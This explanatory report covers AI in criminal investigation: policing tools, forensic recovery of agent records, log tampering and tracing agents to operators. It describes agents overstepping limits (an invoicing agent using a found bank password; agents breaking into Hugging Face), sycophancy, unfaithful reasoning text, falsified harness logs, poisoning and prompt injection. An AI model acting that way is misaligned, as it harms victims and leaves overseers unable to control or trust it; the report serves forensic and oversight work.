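# Criminal investigation by AI systems, and who decides when human and machine investigators disagree

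## What an investigation is, and where machines enter it

A criminal investigation is the work of finding out whether a crime occurred, who committed it, and what evidence would prove it in court. Police officers do most of this work, prosecutors decide whether the evidence justifies a charge, and a court tests that evidence at trial. Police have used software for decades, including licence plate readers and face recognition. Homeland Security News Wire's *Police Use of Artificial Intelligence Grows as Rules Lag Behind* reports that the speed, scope and complexity of the tools have changed. Some now do part of the investigator's job, such as finding the relevant message among a million, identifying a person from an image of their face, or drafting a summary of the case file. An AI system that does such work is a machine investigator.

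Investigators are turning to machines mainly because they have so much data to review. According to *Policing and artificial intelligence* (Muir and O'Connell, 2025), a report for the Police Foundation think tank, the UK's Serious Fraud Office averages about five million documents per investigation. Its investigations take around four and a half years, most of which is spent reviewing data, much of it irrelevant. The head of a digital forensics company, which has an obvious interest in the findings, contributed to the report, but nobody seriously disputes that the backlog exists.

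### The stages and their legal thresholds

Only part of all crime reaches the police. According to *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), an offence comes to their notice either because a victim or witness reports it or because proactive policing turns it up. From there a case passes through much the same stages in the United States as in England and Wales, under different legal tests. (Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own systems, and each EU member state has its own criminal procedure.)

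| Stage | United States | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Police decide whether to open a case; no suspicion of any particular person needed | The same |
| Preservation | Investigators can require an online provider to keep existing records for 90 days, without a judge | Investigators must record and retain material that may be relevant |
| Identification | Investigators follow leads; no threshold | Investigators follow leads; no threshold, but a duty to pursue reasonable lines of inquiry towards and away from a suspect |
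| Suspicion (brief stop) | Officer; reasonable suspicion | Officer; reasonable grounds to suspect, for a stop and search |
| Arrest | Officer, or a judge by warrant; probable cause | Officer; reasonable grounds to suspect an offence, and a need to arrest |
| Search of premises | Usually a judge; probable cause | Often a magistrate; reasonable grounds to believe that an offence occurred and that useful evidence is there |
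| Charge | Prosecutor, with a grand jury for most federal felonies; probable cause | Crown Prosecution Service, or police in lesser cases; normally a realistic prospect of conviction, and a public interest in prosecuting |
| Trial | Jury or judge; proof beyond reasonable doubt | Jury or magistrates; the same standard, usually put to juries as being sure of guilt |

Reasonable suspicion, the American test for a brief stop, requires specific facts that the officer can point to, so a hunch is not enough. Probable cause, a higher standard, requires facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed the offence, or that the place holds evidence of it. The US Supreme Court has declined to turn probable cause into a percentage, which matters once software starts to supply percentages. The English terms can mislead an American reader, because "reasonable grounds to suspect"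 can support an arrest in England, while similar words support only a brief stop in the United States.

Identification, where an investigator turns a mass of records into a name, has no legal threshold of its own in either country. An officer who lawfully holds the records needs no judge's permission to follow a lead, whether it came from a neighbour or from software. In England and Wales, AI activity is most concentrated at the community policing, intelligence and investigation stages, as Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026) reported from a mapping study by Northumbria University. So machines tend to enter where criminal procedure imposes the fewest requirements, and the law tests their output only later, when an officer relies on it to stop, arrest or search someone. UK forces must still comply with the Equality Act 2010 and the Data Protection Act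 2018 whenever they use AI, as the Home Office noted in its factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026).

Phones are a partial exception to that order of events. Since the Supreme Court decided *Riley v. California* in 2014, American police have generally needed a warrant to search a phone taken during an arrest. They must therefore show probable cause before they run the software. But the judge approves the search of the phone, and the warrant need not cover how a program will rank the messages on it.

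### The investigator and the thing investigated

AI can enter a case as the investigator's tool or as the thing under investigation. For the second role, *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) reviews an existing classification with three categories: crimes with AI, in which a person uses it as a weapon or a tool for fraud; crimes against AI, such as corrupting a system's training data; and crimes by AI, in which a system acting autonomously breaks the law. An early real example of the last kind, reported in 2015, was a program that bought illegal goods online.

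Campedelli argues more broadly that criminologists should stop treating AI only as a tool and recognise AI agents as having a form of agency. (An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending messages or running code, with little human direction.) His more modest distinction between deviant, unlawful and criminal conduct is needed even if one doubts the word "agency". Two pricing agents that distort a market without breaking any rule are deviant in his sense, but there is no crime for a detective to investigate.

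Crimes committed with AI are already hard to separate from crimes committed by AI. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its tools to automate breaches of companies and governments. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack executed "without substantial human intervention", as quoted in Axios' *AI is reinventing crime and cops aren't ready*. By Anthropic's account, people had started that attack. The human role was harder to find in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

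Both roles appear in this invented case. A furniture wholesaler uses an AI agent to chase unpaid invoices. The wholesaler is the agent's operator, meaning it deploys the agent and holds the account the agent runs on. The agent finds a customer's banking password in an old email attachment, logs in and pays the wholesaler £40,000. The customer calls the police. A detective obtains 300,000 lines of logs and runs them through a second AI system, which ranks the entries and identifies the wholesaler's credit controller as the likely instigator, because she had typed an instruction to get the money "whatever it takes". The detective reads the same entries and concludes that the controller did not know the password existed.

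The detective is investigating the invoicing agent, and she needs to know what it did and who set it going. The log reader is the machine investigator, and she needs to know whether its conclusion is right. Keeping these roles apart is difficult because both products may run on the same underlying model. In *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*, the UK's policing minister, Sarah Jones, pointed out in June 2026 that most AI products rely on the same narrow set of models.

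### What "authority" means when they disagree

The detective and the log reader now disagree about the credit controller. Asking which of them has authority combines three separate questions: whose judgement is more likely to be right, who may act on it, and who may reverse it.

Whether the detective or the software is more likely to be right is an empirical question, and the answer can change from task to task. The software may well be better at finding one password among 300,000 lines but worse at working out what an impatient employee meant by a phrase. The human standard is not necessarily high. Police Professional's *HMICFRS ‘extremely disappointed’ as forces fail to improve crime investigations* (2026) reports that, by September 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales had rated none of the 13 forces in its new inspection round good at investigating crime. It rated four adequate,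 seven in need of improvement and two inadequate. The inspectorate's ratings did not compare the forces with software, so they are not evidence that a machine would have done better.

The law determines who may act, so only the detective can arrest the controller, however good the log reader is. The Home Office makes the same distinction for its new national AI centre, which will not make operational decisions based on the output of AI models. According to *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, that responsibility stays with chief officers, who head the individual forces.

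More people have the power to reverse a decision. A supervisor can release the controller, a prosecutor can drop the case and a jury can acquit her, but none of them can undo the night she spent in a cell. Reversal differs from an override, which is a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. The detective can override the log reader before anything has happened to anyone. Final authority is the power to make the decision that stands when judgements conflict. Someone who argues that the machine should have final authority because it is more accurate still needs a further premise about accountability, or about which errors people can undo afterwards.

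### From search tool to automatic action

How much this matters depends on how much the software does by itself. A search tool does the least, returning material that an officer asked for. A recommender proposes a suspect or a next step, and a person decides whether to act on it. The most autonomous systems act unless someone stops them.

Flock, a US company with some 120,000 licence plate readers and cameras, sells police a fairly passive search tool and a much more active monitoring tool. Reporters at Wired reconstructed part of its interface from code delivered to officers' browsers, and TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* described the result. An officer can type a free-form query to search video for nearly anything the cameras recorded. The officer can also mark out part of a city and have the software monitor it continuously for, say,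 a "person wearing scrubs". In that mode, the software selects which passer-by to flag and when.

Retrospective face recognition, which compares an image from a past incident with stored photographs, is a recommender. UK police forces run such images against a national database of over 16.5 million facial records. The system lists the most similar faces, and an operator verifies the match before it goes to the investigating officers, according to POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology.

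Hindustan Times' *Good bot, bad bot* describes two examples of automatic action. In the first, an INTERPOL operation launched in March 2026 predicts where stolen money will move next and freezes the accounts within seconds of a transaction. In the second, Australian cameras detect drivers holding phones or not wearing seatbelts, and police issued 300 fines a day based on those detections. The article says 60% of the AI-detected fines were later overturned, and that the cameras had mistaken wallets and glasses cases for phones, but it names no source for the percentage. If the figure is roughly right, drivers were the ones checking the detections, by appealing their fines.

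The labels at both ends are less reliable than they seem. A search tool also determines what investigators never see. Tarun Wig, co-founder of the Indian police supplier Innefu Labs, told NDTV's *How Law Enforcement Is Using AI To Solve Crimes* that AI can narrow the field from 20 million people to some 600,000 or 700,000 repeat offenders. That leaves about 3% of the population and excludes first-time offenders before detectives begin looking.

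A system that only recommends becomes a system that acts once people stop checking it. The Northumbria study found that the "human in the loop", the person meant to review each output, often exists in name only, Police Professional reported. The researchers also warned that people may check less as a tool approaches perfect accuracy, letting rare errors through, and that the danger grows when forces chain tools together. Suppose, as an illustration, that one tool transcribes a call, another translates it and a third summarises it. If each gets 95% of items right, the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, about 86% of items (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) come out right at the end and about one in seven is wrong.

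A tool can influence a decision even when it has no formal role in it. In the West Midlands, an AI model produced a fictitious football match involving Maccabi Tel Aviv, which then entered the police force's decision-making. Jones cited the incident as a failure of training and safeguards.

### What police use in late 2026

Northumbria University and its partners, who interviewed police, lawyers, officials and vendors between May 2025 and January 2026, identified 70 AI tools across the criminal justice system in England and Wales. Of these, 27 were live and around 34 were at pilot or trial stage, which leaves about nine in development. More than half of the 70 came from commercial vendors. According to Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, 41 of the tools can analyse material, 28 can generate new content and 19 can combine inputs to enrich or predict, with some tools counted more than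 once.

Face recognition is the most established of the contentious uses. UK police ran more than 250,000 retrospective searches in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Wrongful arrests have followed some face searches. In March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces were using live face recognition, which scans passers-by, according to POST.

PoliceAI, the new national centre, is mostly a plan so far. It gets £75 million, according to the government's launch announcement of 10 June, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, and Jones called that sum a minimum. Reports often mistakenly give its budget as £115 million, a figure that goes back to Science & Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (January 2026). The £115 million is spread over three years and pays for a group of projects, including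 the centre, redaction software, automated office processes, the handling of non-emergency calls and 40 new live face recognition units. Another £26 million for a national face recognition system brings the package to £141 million.

The centre is to use that money to test AI models once on behalf of all forces, publish a registry of the tools in use (the government promised a first version by the autumn) and help forces adopt what works. It will not host models for day-to-day policing. Its main investigative tools triage and summarise digital evidence and help with disclosure, the prosecution's duty to give the defence relevant material. Up to ten forces are piloting these tools during 2026–27, with a national rollout planned for 2027.

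The government has advertised two early successes. In a kidnapping case, software reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours, and an early guilty plea followed. Software also translated a seized mass of Romanian text, equivalent to half a million e-books, at once, which led to arrests. Both accounts may be accurate, but neither came with an error rate or any description of what the software missed. The promised saving of six million police hours by the end of 2028 is still a target. According to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026), national tools that would let UK investigators use AI on data extracted from phones were still being developed with the US company Palantir in July.

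American figures are more limited. At a roundtable that the National Policing Institute (2026) held in April, 83% of the agencies represented had formally deployed at least one AI tool, and 44% had given no one any AI-specific training. Agencies that send someone to an AI roundtable are not a random sample of US agencies, so the 83% figure probably overstates national adoption.

The most prominent American example involving seized devices relies on a vendor's claim. Exterro, a digital forensics company, said that the FBI used its platform in the 48 hours between the attempted assassination of President Trump at the White House Correspondents' Dinner and the filing of charges, NDTV reported. Because of non-disclosure agreements, the company could not explain how, and its executives described only the usual practice, in which investigators search through messages from seized devices, social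 media accounts and other online traces. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, have been more open about a smaller test, in which they ran recorded jail calls through software from the start-up Closure. Their chief told the local assembly that detectives on some cases listen to over 1,000 hours of such calls in search of a name or a threat, according to Hindustan Times.

Indian agencies use a wide range of AI systems. Delhi Police use face recognition and AI-enabled smart glasses to pick out suspects in crowds. Uttar Pradesh has Crime GPT, which retrieves gang profiles and matches voice samples, and Maharashtra uses MahaCrimeOS AI, developed with Microsoft, on cybercrime cases. The National Investigation Agency uses several states' databases to map links between criminals. NDTV lists all of these systems but gives no accuracy figure for any, and much of its account of what such tools achieve comes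 from the companies that sell them. The Maharashtra government and the engineering institute IIT Bombay are also developing a tool to identify suspected illegal Bangladeshi nationals from their speech patterns, tone and vocabulary. Hindustan Times asked whether the tool will be able to distinguish them from Indian citizens who speak the dialects of West Bengal.

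## Recovering the record of what an AI system did

The detective in the furniture case was fortunate to start with 300,000 lines of logs. In other cases, the software may never have recorded what an investigator needs, or a vendor abroad may hold the record. Researchers use the term "AI forensics" for recovering such records after harm, in a form that can withstand a challenge, though the term also covers the use of AI in ordinary forensic work. They have proposed several procedures for recovering these records but have rarely tested them on real cases.

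### What the investigator can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, base their procedure on what the investigator can access. White-box access means having the model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine its outputs) and its training data. Normally only the vendor has this access. An operator usually has grey-box access, meaning the logs, prompts and other records of the system in use, but not the model. An investigator with black-box access has only the system's inputs and outputs and their timing.

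The levels describe what someone holds, so they can change during a case. A detective may start with a victim's screenshots and reach grey-box access once the operator hands over its server. Access is also more uneven than the labels suggest, since the detective may get the logs but not the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user's message.

| Phase | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
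|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Weights, training data and settings, plus everything in the next column | Logs, prompts, documents the system could look up, records of tool use | Inputs, outputs, timing |
| Preservation | Signed copies of weights and data; a record of the model's lineage | Dated snapshots of documents, logs and configuration | Transcripts, timestamps, the version number the vendor reports |
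| Analysis | Tracing outputs to training examples; comparing weights with a clean copy; checking for backdoors | Matching logs against each other; rebuilding the path of a malicious instruction; rerunning the parts within reach | Probing the live service; studying a surrogate, a substitute model built to imitate it |
| Reporting | A causal account, with high confidence | A partial account, with medium confidence | A description of behaviour, with low confidence |

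Preservation depends on chain of custody, the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and whether it changed. Investigators protect a digital file by computing a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and logging every transfer. This works well for weights and training data, which stay fixed, but an agent's memory and the documents it can look up keep changing while it runs. A snapshot proves their state when the investigator copied them, which may differ from their state when the harm occurred.

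### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers take the most perishable evidence first, so memory comes before disks and disks before archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt that rule, which they take from a 2002 internet guideline called RFC 3227, to AI systems. From the quickest to disappear to the slowest, their order is:

1. The memory of the chips running the model. It holds half-finished calculations, which the next request may overwrite. Recovery after the event is largely an aspiration.
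2. The assembled context, meaning the full text that the model received, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents. It usually vanishes with the request unless the software logged it.
3. Network traffic and tool commands in transit. Only a capture that was already running will have them.
4. The working memory of the server and the agent software. Existing tools can copy it but are poor at interpreting the AI-specific parts.
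5. Logs of requests and responses. These are usually easy to copy, provided that someone had switched logging on.
6. The store of documents that the system can look up. People add, remove and re-index documents, so a copy loses value with time.
7. Saved records of the agent's tool use, and its accumulated memory. Some agent software keeps these and some does not.
8. The model's weights. They are stable, and whoever holds them can copy them easily.
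9. The training data and the history of how the vendor built the model. This is the most stable layer and often the best evidence of tampering, but it usually stays with the original developer.

The practical rule is to first collect the evidence within reach that will disappear soonest, even if more durable evidence would prove more. Investigators can recover the first three layers afterwards only if a recorder was already running, so that part of the list is advice more for operators than for detectives. The American preservation request has the same limitation because it covers only records that already exist.

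Models that run on a suspect's own computer are a partial exception. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), researchers copied the live memory of computers during chats with such models, because what a user types may never be saved to disk. An officer who switches the computer off could lose that text.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also point out that the evidence which best explains a harmful act tends to last longest, but the people who first suffer the harm are the least likely to have access to it.

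### One fraud, three investigations

In their hypothetical example, a regulated financial advice firm uses an agent supplied by a vendor. The agent can look up documents, read each customer's history and execute transactions, subject to policy checks. Over several weeks it starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually triggers a transaction that nobody authorised.

There are several possible causes. Someone may have poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a job. The document store may contain a corrupted entry, or the agent may have read text containing hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection. A model update or weak controls on the transaction tool could also be the cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that investigators should consider that there may have been no attack, because a model working as built can still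 produce harmful output. In that case, the police may have no outside culprit to find.

The firm has grey-box access. It freezes the document store and exports its records with hashes and timestamps. It then matches these up and finds that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the steering and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured. It reports this with medium confidence because it cannot look inside the model.

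The vendor can trace the steering to training data. It preserves the weights and the fine-tuning data, then applies training-data attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much particular training examples contributed to an output. These methods link the steering to poisoned examples, a finding that Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade as high confidence.

The regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm passes on. It saves transcripts and the version numbers it was given, then learns that the vendor has already updated the model. Using a surrogate, it can show that the harmful advice was systematic. It can't tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the input someone gave it, so it assigns low confidence to its conclusion. The firm's final incident report grades each claim separately instead of giving one overall verdict.

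The vendor's "high" looks generous. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that attribution methods are often approximate in large models, sensitive to assumptions and hard for others to reproduce. Even full access doesn't guarantee an answer. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial. The vendor is also a possible culprit. In the example it found the fault in its own model, but if it had cleared itself, neither the firm nor the regulator could have checked.

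Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, catalogued the traces that an AI system leaves from design to use and asked which of them investigators can already analyse. They advise starting with ordinary documents, such as policies, test results, audits and version histories, and examining the model only as a last resort, because no reliable method exists for doing so. They tried their catalogue on one case, the US investigation of a 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving test car. The 30 AI-related items they found in the public file included many ordinary policies, on matters such as driver fatigue and phone use.

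Both positions can be right, because Dehghantanha and Homayoun stress what evidence could prove if the analysis were dependable, while Staeves and colleagues stress what an investigator can analyse now. A detective with a suspect in custody should probably follow the advice of Staeves and colleagues.

### What one agent left on a disk

OpenClaw is a popular open-source personal assistant that people install on their own machines and instruct through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It can run commands, send email and control a web browser. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) report what they believe is the first forensic study of such an assistant.

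They first read the source code to learn where the program stores data. Then they installed it on a simulated Linux computer, copied the whole disk, performed one action (sending the agent a message, for example) and copied the disk again. They compared the two copies and listed every file that was created, deleted, renamed or edited, or that had a changed timestamp. After filtering out the operating system's background activity, they checked the contents of the remaining files against what they had typed.

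| What they recovered | What it can show | The catch |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Messages, tool commands and their results, and whatever reasoning text the model's vendor released | External edits to the agent's files do not appear |
| Configuration file and older backups | Which model, permissions and message channels applied at roughly what date | Dates are approximate |
| Persona, user-profile and memory files | The agent's standing instructions and what it had stored about its user | They keep changing after the incident |
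| Scheduled tasks and their run records | Actions with no user request just before them | Some run outside the main transcript |
| Register of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts | Which work the agent delegated | Entries may vanish an hour after creation |
| Runtime logs | When each tool ran, and sometimes which tools were available | The program deletes files over 24 hours old, usually at start-up |

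The transcripts are the richest source. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so an examiner can still read it. The logs are much easier to lose. OpenClaw's log clean-up runs early in start-up, so opening the program on a seized machine could destroy evidence. Officers should work from a copy of the disk.

Gruber and Hilgert sort these traces into five groups: reasoning, identity and configuration, knowledge, communication, and actions. The grouping is mainly useful as a checklist. An earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's software for running several agents together, recovered no reasoning or action records. Its researchers had not treated those as types of evidence, and AutoGen had also dropped its runtime logging.

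### From an act back to its origin

To find out why an agent did something, the examiner starts at the tool command and reads the transcript backwards. Each command carries an identifier that links it to its result. If the wholesaler's invoicing agent had been OpenClaw, the detective would find the command that logged in to the customer's bank and read what came before it.

She might find a user's message, which on Telegram includes the sender's name, account number and the time. She might find that the agent had just read an old memory entry about pursuing late payers. If the run record shows a scheduled task and no recent message, the schedule started the agent, although a person may have asked for that schedule weeks earlier. Or the idea of using the password may first appear in the agent's own reasoning text.

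When OpenClaw starts a subagent, the subagent's transcript labels the main agent's instructions as coming from a "user". An examiner who doesn't know this could attribute a machine's instruction to the credit controller. She also has to distinguish the full transcript from what the controller saw, because with some models, OpenClaw hides tool activity and intermediate reasoning from the user. A password in the transcript therefore doesn't prove that the controller knew about it. If the logs contain tool commands missing from the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript.

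Gruber and Hilgert then grade each act's autonomy in one of four ways: the user directly instructed it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent initiated it, or the evidence does not settle the matter. The bank login would probably fall in the second group, because "whatever it takes" is ambiguous. The scale has no numerical test, and they describe this stage as interpretation because it uncovers no new traces.

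Staeves and colleagues are more cautious about this step. They judge that established techniques can show what actions an AI system performed, but that linking those actions to a user's input needs techniques that don't exist yet. A transcript shows that the controller's message came before the login, but not that the agent would have left the bank account alone without the message. Showing that takes further tests, such as rerunning the episode without the message.

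The OpenClaw findings also come from one version of fast-changing software on one operating system. Gruber and Hilgert examined only the disk, not live memory or network traffic, and did not test how long the traces survive.

### Why the same request may not produce the same act

An examiner may not be able to reproduce the harm by rerunning the agent. Gruber and Hilgert couldn't get OpenClaw to behave identically twice, even when they held fixed everything they could control. Given the same request for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a list of routine checks.

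Running an AI agent again may not reproduce what it did the first time, for three reasons. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one) and normally picks among them partly at random, so the same text can lead to different plans. The text the model receives also differs slightly between runs, because the agent's memory and files change. Finally, outside services may reply differently the next time.

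A model on a vendor's servers can give different answers to the same prompt even when random choice is turned off. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely token. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reports that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens and began to diverge at the 103rd. The cause was server load, which affects how many requests the server processes in a batch. Batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers, which changes the rounding and can eventually change which token the model picks.

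Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation with software that does the arithmetic the same way whatever the batch size. Its first version reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%, and another team later cut that loss to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The slowdown gives vendors a reason not to run the software all the time. Even when they do, a rerun is valid only on the same hardware and software versions. An examiner is much better placed with a model that runs locally and handles one request at a time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that such a model replays exactly if the examiner fixes the seed, the number that starts its random choices.

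A rerun that does not reproduce the harm is therefore weak evidence of innocence. Suppose an agent acts harmfully in 5% of runs, independently each time. The chance that 20 reruns all miss the behavior is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and an examiner would need 59 reruns to bring that below 5%. The firm in the fraud example cleared the suspicious document because its reruns did not reproduce the steering, so it ought to say how many it ran.

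The best remedy is to save every model output as it is produced, along with the full input, the settings and the software versions. An examiner can then rerun the ordinary code around the model using the saved outputs. This reconstructs what happened but doesn't estimate how often the agent would do the same thing again.

### When the model has since changed

Vendors often sell access to a fixed version of a model, but they can still change the system without changing the version name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of the Grok chatbot with an altered system prompt. An examiner who tests a service a month after the events under investigation may be testing a different system.

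Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing safeguard "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that would tie an output to the exact model, configuration, retrieved documents and serving conditions that produced it. No standard form exists. *AEX* (2026) proposes part of it, a signature binding each response to its request, but the signature would not prove which model weights were running.

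Stronger proofs exist on a small scale. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a method that proves a model ran correctly without revealing its weights. It works for models with up to 13 billion weights and takes up to 15 minutes per proof. This method and related ones need the vendor's cooperation. Without it, a customer can compare samples from the service with samples from a reference copy of the weights. In one evaluation, this comparison detected a range of alterations with a median success rate of 77.4%. If the model is closed, the customer has no reference copy and can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones.

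So a regulator needs answers that someone saved before the change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that can detect a single step of fine-tuning from the probabilities that some services return with each token. Only 23% of the endpoints its researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors' models, returned these probabilities. Even after detecting a change, investigators can test the old model only if the vendor kept it and is willing, or legally obliged, to give them access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that no standard disclosure procedure exists.

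### When the log is missing or false

An intact log may still be incomplete. The program that runs an agent and carries out its tool commands, often called a harness, usually also writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

They also found real gaps in the records of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. It rejects any model reply that contains several tool commands, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one similar reason, commands were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, though each record looked complete.

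A chain of hashes, in which each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before, can't reveal that an entry was false when it was written. Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify its own hash-chained record in 28 runs, omitting a reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the rest, and the chain verified every time. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a tamper-evident log can't show events it never recorded. Chain of custody has the same limit, since it starts when an officer takes the file and can't verify what the operator's software did earlier.

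It did help to keep a second record, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model and of every program the harness started. Checking against that record exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, with no false alarms on 84 untouched records. The operator could still falsify the second record, but it can be checked against the vendor's stored copies, which matched it exactly for all 708 model calls in those runs. A detective who doubts an operator's logs should therefore ask the vendor for its copies quickly, before they expire.

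*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log inputs, tool commands, results and reasoning, including rejected plans. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that any memory the agent can write to needs to be saved in full, even if it has a version number, because manipulated text may be gone after the incident.

The law requires less. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically, but *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the Act does not specify a log of an agent's session. The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). An invoice-chasing agent would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

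### When the stated reasons are not the cause

The most tempting evidence in a transcript is the model's explanation of what it is about to do. In the furniture case, it might read like a confession or an accusation against the controller. But investigators often don't get the original text. Gruber and Hilgert found that vendors of leading models such as Claude and Gemini release summaries of the reasoning and keep the full version encrypted, though they still considered the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative.

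Even the complete text may leave out what drove the output. Researchers have tested this by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether a model that used the hint mentions it. In a 2025 study cited by *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models that used the hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. The study used test questions, so the rate could be quite different for agents doing office work. But *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that such text can be persuasive even when it misdescribes how the model reached its answer, which is a problem if a jury reads it.

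Investigators should still preserve the agent's stated reasoning, marked as full text or summary, because it can point to a document or message worth checking. But better preservation will not make it truthful. Methods that look inside the model for the real cause might eventually help, but Staeves and colleagues note that nobody has evaluated these methods' forensic value or measured the uncertainty in their results. Until someone does, a detective should treat the agent's stated reason as a lead and look for support in records that the model did not write.

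## Tracing a harmful act to an operator and to a cause

The detective in the furniture case knew from the start whose agent had taken the money, because the money went to the wholesaler. Suppose instead that the money went to a bank account in a false name, and that the customer has only a series of polite emails about an overdue invoice, written by an AI agent that is still writing to him. The detective has to find out who runs the agent before she can ask anyone for its logs. If several agents took part, she also has to work out which of them made a difference.

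### The victim sees the act and the vendor sees the account

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) defines "agent attribution" as linking an observed act by an AI agent to the account and operator behind it. The customer has the emails, the sender's address and the times. The vendor whose model wrote the emails has the text of every request and the account that sent it, but doesn't see what the agent did with the answers. Neither can match an email to an account, and the customer doesn't know which vendor to ask. Hugging Face had the same problem in July 2026, when it could watch and contain the intrusion but couldn't tell from the traffic that OpenAI was the source.

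Human fraudsters also hide behind false names, and Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already solve individual cases by combining platform records, network logs, payment trails and court orders. They worry about volume, because one operator can run many agents at once and each incident needs its own inquiry across several companies. They propose a shortcut for agents that use a model on a vendor's servers, including open models that a hosting company runs for its customers.

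### Placing a signal and searching for it

The method has four steps:

1. An authorised body, such as a police unit, puts something distinctive into content that the agent will read.
2. It notes when the agent read the content, then sends each vendor the signal and a narrow time window around that moment, with some allowance for queues and inaccurate clocks.
3. The vendor searches the model inputs of every session that was active in the window. It does this on its own systems, so the police see nobody else's conversations.
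4. The vendor ranks the sessions that match. It can then warn or suspend the account holder, or pass the candidates to the police for further legal process.

The detective could make up a reference, "query HX-4471-QD", and have the customer in the furniture case reply to the latest email saying that payment is waiting on it. The agent has to read the reply to answer it, so the reference should appear in a request to the model, next to an account number.

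An exact string like this is easy to search for, but ordinary processing can destroy it. Speech recognition may transcribe a code wrongly, and some agents summarise a page before passing it to the model. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use signals that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood combined with the way the caller frames a request. The authorised body secretly picks a combination of properties from a longer list, and the vendor counts a session as a match if it finds enough of them, say three out of five. Each property is common on its own, but far fewer sessions have three of the chosen five.

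If nobody can write to the agent directly, the police have to guess where it will go next and place the signal there. When they guess wrong, they get no match, which is better than getting a false one.

Planting a signal works only while the agent is still active. Afterwards, the detective can use a passage the agent has already read, provided it is long enough and unique within the time window. One of the customer's earlier emails might work if the vendor still has its logs.

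Something close to this has happened once in public. An American federal agent was chatting undercover with the administrator of several dark-web child abuse sites when the administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and responses. The government then obtained a warrant for OpenAI's data on whoever had entered those prompts. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) relays a report that it was the first known federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data. OpenAI apparently complied by providing a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. But the police had planted nothing, and the prompts came from a person. According to Infor.pl's *Masz AI w telefonie?*, investigators also didn't need OpenAI's data to identify the suspect, because he had already revealed enough in the undercover chats.

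### How often the search finds the right session

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on 200,000 conversations they generated with a small language model, on web pages sampled from a public archive, and on an agent they built to attack 15 deliberately vulnerable websites. When the operator wasn't trying to hide, the search recovered every exact reference code planted in the conversations and the attack exercises. On web pages, the difficulty was getting the code to the model. When a second language model first extracted each page's content, the eight placements that survived best, out of 30 tested, got the code through more than 60% of the time.

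Signals based on meaning and style are harder to find. In these results, the researchers planted five properties each time.

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions that matched anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Attack exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

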